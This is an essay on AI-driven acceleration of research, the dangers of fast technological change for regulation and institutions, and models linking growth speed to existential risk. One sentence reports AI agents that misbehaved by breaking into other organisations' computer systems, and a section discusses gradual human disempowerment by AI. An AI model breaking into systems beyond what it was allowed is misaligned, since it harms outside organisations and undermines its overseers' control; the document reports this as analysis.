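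Many technologies help to improve later versions of themselves without making progress accelerate. The Xerox 914, an office copier released in 1959, presumably saved Xerox's engineers some time, and they may have designed the next copier a little sooner. The effect died out because faster copying is only a small part of designing a copier. AI progress could also fail to accelerate, even if AI did all the research. Suppose one generation of AI designs a successor that performs twice as well, but that successor manages an improvement of only 50 per cent, and the one after that only 25 per cent. Progress would slow even though every generation was better than the last.

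Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this depends on three numbers: how much more efficient AI software becomes when research effort rises, how much more capable AI becomes when its software is more efficient, and how much research effort rises when AI is more capable. Each round of improvement is proportionally larger than the last if the three numbers multiply to more than one, and smaller if they multiply to less than one, in which case the acceleration fades.

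They set the first number at one because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort about doubles efficiency. For the second, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore breaks even if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort again, or about 15 per cent more effort per point.

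Nobody has measured the third number directly, so the estimate is rough. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. The best models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about tenfold. The true figure is probably below 9 per cent, because the engineers probably overestimated the benefit and because research also needs computing power. But the benefit per point seems to be rising, so the latest points may add more than the average.

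This is consistent with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing. AI can make progress much faster under those conditions even if it can't keep accelerating progress on its own.

Tadepalli reaches a less discouraging result with a different model. He objects that many earlier models treat enough weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. If that were right, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It must learn to do new kinds of research task, because the tasks left to people would otherwise limit the pace of research. It must also take less computing power to run, or developers will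 have to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

He scores each kind of improvement so that anything above one is fast enough. The ability to do new tasks scores 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) and cheapness scores 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52), so cheapness is the likelier obstacle. Both are above one in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only show how uncertain the published evidence is. Almost half the uncertainty is about how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which is a large omission because experiments took about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

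*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains why a self-sustaining loop need not produce an almost vertical rise in capability. It builds on an old example in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed, in two years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so there are infinitely many doublings within four years. This requires the time per trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. If every trip takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

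Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, because a better training process takes months to develop and a new way of making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while the trips got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. That would be enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, provided it did not level off too early.

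AI researchers have been fairly sceptical. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median researcher in one survey gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after AI reaches a high level of general ability.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is responding to models like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months and becomes infinite at eighteen months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders offer little. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.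 The claim that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade is one of these weaker claims, though most of his objections apply to it to some degree.

One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad adds that replacing people with AI researchers doesn't help, because the problems themselves get harder. He is right, but the models above already include this effect. With β at 2.4, technology still speeds up as long as research effort grows fast enough, and slows down again once effort stops growing. The objection is therefore strong against an endless explosion but weaker against a single very fast decade.

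Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If a process has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This rules out a thousandfold acceleration but still allows a century of progress in a decade, which is a tenfold one. To achieve that, AI would have to enormously speed up about nine-tenths of the work in a typical field. If it made only half the steps instantaneous, the pace of progress would only double. Bottlenecks slow progress less in Tadepalli's model, because people who no longer have to do the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, and extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another.

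His fourth reason is that energy, capital and the laws of physics limit every kind of growth. Ord agrees and lists several limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the data available for training. The disagreement is about how far away these limits are. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that a language model uses 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood, which suggests that software could improve a lot. They assume a future model with human-level ability, so the actual room for improvement could be much smaller or larger.

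The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. Ord shows that this depends on the scale, because Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one, so a program that gains the same number of points every year is improving its odds exponentially. But this doesn't show that better AI gets proportionally more research done. To find out whether it does, researchers need measurements like the ones Cunningham and colleagues are asking AI companies to publish.

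Thorstad is most persuasive when he questions the evidence for sustained growth. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines. He compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example, from a time when the easy discoveries were still available. Measurements from 2026 have the same limitation. Even if AI passed the 15 per cent threshold next year, it might fall below it again. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI is good at improving only some parts of the software. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

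### What AI has contributed so far

The best evidence that AI can do research comes from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that the number of lines of finished code each engineer produced per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI can easily write more code than anyone needs. Comparing research decisions is more informative. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI values the work but doesn't measure the benefit.

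AI does best when it has a clear target. The newest models that Cunningham and colleagues discuss generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a program, but they did badly at complex debugging. Even with a clear target, AI's progress can stall. A METR experiment compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. People's work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but they had almost stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, a level of spending at which people were still making progress. If this is typical, a company can't get a breakthrough just by running more copies of an agent.

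Mathematics also gives AI clear targets, because a computer can check many answers and some proofs. As early as 2022, AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. AI programs spend much of their time multiplying matrices, so such a discovery can help AI itself. By September 2026, a model could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Mathematicians need no laboratory, so if ideas come faster, little prevents results from coming faster too.

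Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output in the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in software, mathematics and similar fields, and that it might solve old mathematical problems while progress in messier fields stays slow. So far the wider effects are small. In a 2026 survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

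How much this matters for a physical science depends on how its researchers spend their time. A materials scientist who mostly simulates compounds and then makes a few of them might soon work several times as fast. For a drug that takes two years to design and eight to test, instant design would cut the total from ten years to eight. Better-designed drugs might also fail less often, and companies could test more of them at once, so patients might get many more new drugs a year even though each took almost as long as before. Documented progress in code and mathematics suggests that design will take less than two years, but it is very little evidence about how long testing will take.

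## Why would fast change be more dangerous than slow change?

Acceleration becomes dangerous when it is uneven, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If everything on Earth became ten times as fast, including thought, elections and drug trials, the same events would happen in the same order, just on earlier dates. But if technology speeds up and people don't, the effect is much the same as if technology had kept its old pace and people had slowed down.

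### A missile crisis in 31 hours

To show what fast change would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

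President Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the president and his advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. On the first day, most of the advisers favoured an air strike on the missile sites, and they argued for several days before the president settled on a naval blockade. The Americans didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. This is only one case, and governments have also made terrible decisions slowly. But here we can compare the first idea with the one chosen after days of argument, and the later one was almost certainly safer.

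MacAskill and Moorhouse also reverse the comparison by imagining that technology advanced at its historical pace between 1925 and 2025, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. New weapons and medicines would have appeared when they actually did, but people would have had about a tenth of the usual time to understand them. People would have had to rely on someone else to do the inventing, much as they would rely on AI if it did most of the research.

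Good advice from AI might help a great deal, but a president with 100 minutes a day would still have only 100 minutes to read it. Some delays also have little to do with thinking. The United States held 25 presidential elections between 1925 and 2025, and it will hold two or three in any decade, however much technology changes. The country's drug regulator has to announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. During the pandemic, its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the notice rule was one reason. An AI could have prepared the committee's papers in an hour, but the notice period would have been just as long.

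They claim that people would find it much harder to make good decisions during the accelerated decade than during a century at the normal pace. They don't say the decade would be worse overall, since people would also get the benefits sooner.

### Fifty technologies at once

Suppose a country gets a dangerous new technology every two years and takes ten years to make each one safe to live with, by finding out what harm it does, passing laws and training inspectors. Because of this ten-year adaptation lag, about five technologies are not yet safe at any given time. If new technologies arrive ten times as often and the lag stays the same, that number rises to about 50.

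Fast change is more dangerous because all 50 technologies compete for the attention of the same people. A legislature that can deal with one technology every two years would need a century to work through 50, so the lag would grow well beyond ten years. If each technology were still unsafe for only ten years, as before, speed would bring the harms forward without making any one technology more harmful.

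The country would also learn less from experience. At the old pace, it makes the first technology safe by the time the sixth arrives, and can apply what it learned. At the new pace, it introduces 50 more technologies before the first is safe, so if its testing has a flaw, it may make the same mistake 50 times.

Fast change is more dangerous than slow change mainly when mistakes are hard to undo. A company that releases a faulty update to a word processor can withdraw it the next day, so it can tolerate a faulty update every month. Nobody can withdraw a weapon's design once it is public. Other mistakes are hard to undo because the harm takes so long to appear. Asbestos usually makes people ill decades after they breathe it in, so if builders had adopted it ten times as fast, they would have put it into far more homes before doctors understood the danger.

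David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses have come to depend on it and people have formed habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Faster change worsens this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, if people come to depend on a technology sooner but its harms take just as long to appear. Suppose a harm takes eight years to appear and an industry takes 20 years to become dependent on the technology. The government then has 12 years in which it knows about the harm and can still fix it cheaply. If the industry becomes dependent in two years, the government learns of the harm six years after that.

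Scholars of law and technology call the law's failure to keep up with technology the pacing problem. Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise their rules, and courts take years to decide cases. As a result, some technologies fall under rules written for older ones, and others under no rules at all. A 1986 American law, for instance, let investigators read emails without a warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Its drafters assumed that anyone who left mail on a server for that long had abandoned it.

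### Laws and model releases

AI is now the main example of the pacing problem. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use, which doesn't suit a model that people can use for almost anything. Lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and they added rules for general-purpose models before the Act came into force in August 2024. Under one of these rules, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

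The next month, OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Bengio and colleagues point out that such models are a problem for thresholds based on training, because developers can make them more capable by using more computing power for each answer instead of for training. The drafters foresaw that the figure might go out of date, and the Act lets the Commission revise it without a new law.

California moved faster, though its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A state senator introduced the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. A duty to publish is less likely to become outdated than a technical threshold, but it also restricts developers less. METR's doubling times imply that even in that one year,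 the time horizon of the best models doubled about three or four times.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), four leading companies released major new models within 25 days in the last weeks before SB 53 took effect. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing too quickly for a yearly schedule. Yet *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that countries take years to negotiate international rules and that national rules don't match each other.

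These dates show that the law lags behind AI, but they don't measure the harm this causes. Existing laws still cover fraud committed with AI, and courts can apply old rules about negligence to new products, though it is uncertain how well those rules suit general-purpose AI. Governments can also act too early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may leave a country stuck with rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave it unprotected. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, and faster progress makes it harder because the evidence goes out of date sooner.

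Many people who build AI worry about the lag. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen of the 25 raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

The 17 can't represent AI researchers in general, because most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, and the team found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Technical doubts about explosive growth also came up in 16 interviews, and one researcher at a leading company expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

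In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 81 per cent of a European panel of experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years. Opinions like these show that the fear is common among experts, but the dates of laws are better evidence that regulation lags behind technology.

### Electric motors and AI subscriptions

A fast-improving technology causes fast change only if people adopt it quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people won't. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of the products. Each has its own speed limit, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal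 technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. If they are right, institutions will have much longer to adapt than one would guess from a chart of AI progress.

Factories are the standard historical case. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often began by replacing the engine with one large motor, and a discussion published by O'Reilly notes that they gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s. Steam had been slow as well. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only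 after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) restates the view that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though in their own tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. In medicine, for example, people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon tend to overlook the years that clinical trials take, and people who point this out tend to stop there. Kapoor and colleagues want to go further and ask whether trials could become faster, for instance through simulation. A faster regulator might also spot dangerous drugs sooner, so such reform could shorten the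 adaptation lag as well as speed up technology.

Adoption figures are a fair test of their view, but Benaich (2026) warns in *AI adoption in 2026* that there is no single adoption rate, because surveys count different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) reports the Bureau's results for all firms, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports them by firm size. The payments company Ramp checks whether the businesses in its data paid for AI in a given month. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

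| What the figure counts | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% in early October 2026 |
| US firms with at least 250 employees (Census Bureau, average of six surveys) | about 30% in February 2026, about 41% in October 2026 |
| US firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 55.9% in September 2026 |
| Firms in four countries that use AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% in early 2026 |

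Ramp's figure comes from its own sample of businesses, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the figure misses free tools and AI inside other software. Adoption also varies widely by industry, with software and publishing highest and hotels and restaurants lowest. The Census figures are easier to compare over time, at least until 19 October 2026, when, because of an executive order, the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

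Most of this use is shallow. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. They expected it to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had not changed how many people they employed, compared with 94.6 per cent two years earlier.

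So far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the broad economy. The share of American firms using AI rose by about two-fifths between November 2025 and October 2026. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would have grown about eightfold in that time. If the share of firms keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, it will reach 90 per cent in roughly eight more years.

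AI will probably take less than the forty years that factories needed to adopt electricity. New technologies often spread faster in the middle than at the start, and AI has already spread faster than the personal computer did. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week. Firms can also use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have, while electricity required new wiring and often new buildings.

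The longer historical record is also fairly encouraging. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that institutions eventually absorbed every earlier shift, from the printing press to nuclear weapons and the internet. It proposes watching whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years or AI overwhelms them within months. Employment has hardly had to adapt yet. But institutions took decades to absorb the printing press, so the record is less encouraging about a technology that might bring several such shifts in one decade.

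### One attacker and 10,000 hospitals

Slow adoption protects people mainly from harms that depend on widespread use. Thousands of factories had to reorganise before electricity delivered most of its benefits, but one group can do great harm with a technology that hardly anyone else uses. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, before any power station ran on nuclear energy. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

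A few users could cause the harm. In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A single novice who succeeded could cause a disaster, regardless of how many firms used AI.

Fast change could also come from a few developers. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents misbehaved, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. Developers may also stop releasing their best systems. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. In that case, governments would have to adapt to systems they had never seen.

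Defence, however, often depends on adoption. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in software that 10,000 hospitals use. The software's maker may write a fix within a day, but every hospital has to install it. If 90 per cent do so within a month, 1,000 hospitals are still open to attack, and an attacker needs only one. If the maker can update every copy automatically, the danger may last only hours. The adaptation lag can therefore be much shorter when one organisation can protect everyone than when thousands have to act separately.

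Narayanan and Kapoor think the best answer to catastrophic risks is to make society more resilient. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence. This view is closer to the argument from pace than readers might expect from the word "normal". If organisations change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor say, thousands of hospitals can't become resilient in a few months, so the work has to start well before the danger is obvious.

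### Losing influence slowly

Slow change gives people more time, but that helps only if they notice that they need it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through small, steady improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or AI systems working together to seize power.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, so a government whose people became poor would soon be short of money. If AI did most of the work, a government could live mainly on taxes on AI profits and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. AI companies would also have more money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing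 more people. AI might also give governments more influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise against the change.

All of this could happen slowly. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and their share falls by one percentage point a year. No single year looks like an emergency, and every election has more urgent issues, but after 40 years wages make up only 20 per cent and most workers have lost much of their bargaining power. People might not recognise such a gradual decline as a crisis, whereas everyone involved in the Cuban Missile Crisis knew they were in one. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

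*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like this one assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors. If this loss of influence damaged the economy and the state enough, AI progress might stop too, though a collapse on that scale would also be dangerous.

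The scenario also assumes that people make little use of the political power they still have in the early decades. Voters who had watched their wages fall for 20 years might well elect a government that taxed AI companies heavily and shared out the money. In a country that votes every four years, they would have ten elections to do this if the decline took 40 years, but only one or two if it took five.

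A slow loss of influence is therefore easier to correct than a fast one, as premise 2 implies, but it could still happen if nobody treated it as urgent. Slowing AI down would give people more chances to act, but they might not take them. Slowing it down might also expose people for longer to dangers that later technology would remove. Economists have included this possibility in a formal model of speed and survival.

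## Could faster progress make humanity safer?

If the world is already in danger, slower progress exposes people to that danger for longer. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, model this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk of catastrophe is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. If so, faster progress could improve humanity's chances even if premise 2 is true.

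The model covers existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The hazard rate, δ, is the probability of such a catastrophe per unit of time. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The probability that the catastrophe never happens is e<sup>−X</sup>, which is about 90 per cent if X is 0.1 and 37 per cent if X is 1. X can be larger than 1 because it isn't a probability. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, X is infinite and humanity's chance of long-term survival is zero.

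### From a hundred dangerous years to ten

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year and is perfectly safe afterwards. If the stage lasts 100 years, X is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37 per cent. If technology advances ten times as fast, the stage lasts ten years, X is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90 per cent.

The general result comes from a change of variables. The obvious way to calculate cumulative risk is to add up the danger over time:

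X = ∫ δ dt

If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, the same total can be added up over levels of technology instead:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A. Because speed is in the denominator, doubling it over some range of levels halves the risk from that range, however dangerous those levels are. Cumulative risk falls because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. People who live through the acceleration may well think it has made the future more dangerous, because the yearly hazard may rise sooner than it otherwise would. If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because a catastrophe is certain either way.

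State risk is danger that lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, such as the risk of war with existing nuclear weapons. If technology stopped advancing for good, the hazard rate would stay above zero, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might then be safer than a year now, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

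At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, however, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,000 years, and a ten-year pause lowers the chance of survival by only about one percentage point. The model is therefore a strong argument against stopping technological progress permanently, but a much weaker one against a pause that makes the next step safer.

### Safety as a luxury

Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that without such a reason, anyone who speeds up progress to reduce risk is acting on "blind hope". Their reason is that richer societies buy more safety. Economists have suggested a similar pattern for pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to prioritise clean air. This upside-down U is called a Kuznets curve.

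In their model, a society can consume everything its technology allows or give up some consumption to reduce risk, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share the society consumes, the hazard rate is proportional to A<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>. Both exponents are positive, so technology becomes more dangerous as it advances unless people make larger sacrifices. A poor society consumes everything, because extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth less to it. A rich society gains little from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it gives up a growing share for safety. People also have more reason to pay for safety today if they expect to be much richer later.

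Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 35% as much to someone who is twice as rich. In this model, humanity can survive in the long run only if γ is above 1, and many economic estimates suggest that it is. Society must also be able to reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and spending all its gains from new technology on safety.

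Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with γ at 1.5 and a present hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a figure popularized by the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rate rises until about the middle of this century and then falls, and humanity's chance of survival from now on is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and adding one percentage point to the risk of an AI catastrophe would cancel the gain.

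The simulation also assumes that governments choose the best balance between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from that. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. The world gives up more than this for safety, since regulation also reduces consumption. But each country has a reason to spend too little, because most of the people its spending protects live elsewhere. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the model, adds that there is little empirical evidence for the model's equation linking danger to production and safety spending.

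AI creates a further problem for this argument. In the model, technology makes people richer as fast as it makes the world more dangerous. But if firms adopt AI slowly and one laboratory can use it to design a new weapon, the danger may come years before most people are rich enough to want much more protection.

### When the step is dangerous

Transition risk is the danger that comes from moving to a new technology, or from the speed of that move. A virology laboratory that creates an unfamiliar virus takes this kind of risk, as does a company that switches on an AI whose behaviour it can't predict.

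Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If progress is ten times as fast, a given stage takes a tenth of the time, but the hazard rate during it is 10<sup>ζ</sup> times as high. The total risk from that stage is therefore multiplied by 10<sup>ζ−1</sup>.

If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the risk. In Russian roulette, pulling the trigger three times in a minute is as dangerous as pulling it three times in a year, if the player spins the cylinder each time. If ζ is 2, going ten times as fast multiplies the risk by ten. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a step at normal speed, its chance would fall to 37 per cent, the reverse of the example about state risk.

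ζ could be above 1 because the same regulators and engineers have to check more things at once. But some protection covers many dangers together. A city that tests its wastewater for viruses can detect an accident at any of its laboratories, and it pays for the testing only once. If society chooses the best policy and has already begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the values of β and γ in the simulation, that limit is 5 instead of 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this is too optimistic for protection such as safety equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

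Most real technologies involve both kinds of risk. Suppose that state risk adds 1 to X if progress continues at its normal speed, that transition risk adds 0.04, and that ζ is 2. There is then a best speed, at five times the normal one:

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.04 | 35% |
| 5 times | 0.20 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.40 | 61% |
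| 25 times | 0.04 | 1.00 | 35% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result in the 2025 paper. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they write that the safest growth rate may be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. That rate could still be lower than the present one, so the result doesn't show that slowing down is nearly always a mistake, as 2PM concludes. If transition risk in the table were 4 at normal speed instead of 0.04, the best speed would be half the normal one. Nobody has measured this risk for AI.

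Estimates of how much existential risk would remain if research stopped differ widely. In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 draft that began this line of work, a commenter started from Ord's estimates, which imply a 19 per cent chance of a human-made existential catastrophe within a century. Removing unaligned AI and other dangers that depend on future inventions left between 0.3 and 4 per cent. A reply pointed out that the 19 per cent covers the whole century, and suggested that the present hazard rate might be only 1 per cent per century. Most of that would come from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, so stopping research would reduce it only to about 0.8 per cent.

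Stopping technological progress today might hardly change this year's danger but prevent most of the danger later in the century. The AI systems that people fear most do not exist yet, so the risk from them is mainly transition risk. The argument for hurrying towards general AI to reduce state risk is therefore mostly about other dangers, such as nuclear war, that AI might help to reduce.

### Safeguards that follow the calendar

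Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster progress is fatal even though the speed of the step adds no danger of its own. The danger depends on the level of technology and on the date. Let the hazard rate be

δ(t) = A(t) × (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>, with A(t) = (1 + t)<sup>k</sup>

A is the level of technology, and the hazard rate rises in proportion to it. The factor (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup> represents laws, habits and other safeguards that improve over time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Multiplying A by this factor gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)<sup>k−2</sup>, where k sets the pace of technology, which does not advance if k is 0. The sum of the hazard rate over all time is X = 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

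If t counts centuries, the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year, as in the first example:

| Pace of technology | Chance of surviving one century | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 61% | 37% |
| k = 0.5 | 56% | 14% |
| k = 1 | 50% | 0% |

When k is 1, the world keeps getting safer. The hazard rate halves in the first century and falls to a tenth of its starting level after nine. But it falls too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain. The best policy here is to hold technology still while safeguards improve. That policy would be fatal if safeguards depended on technology.

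Most of the disagreement about speed is about whether protection advances along with technology or at its own pace. If AI produces vaccines, software fixes and ways of checking other AI systems as quickly as it produces new dangers, faster progress also improves protection. If protection depends on treaties, court cases and long drug trials, technology can outpace it. One way to tell which is true is to ask whether the world would be much safer after a ten-year pause in technology. For the regulation of AI, it probably would be, because lawmakers would have time to catch up.

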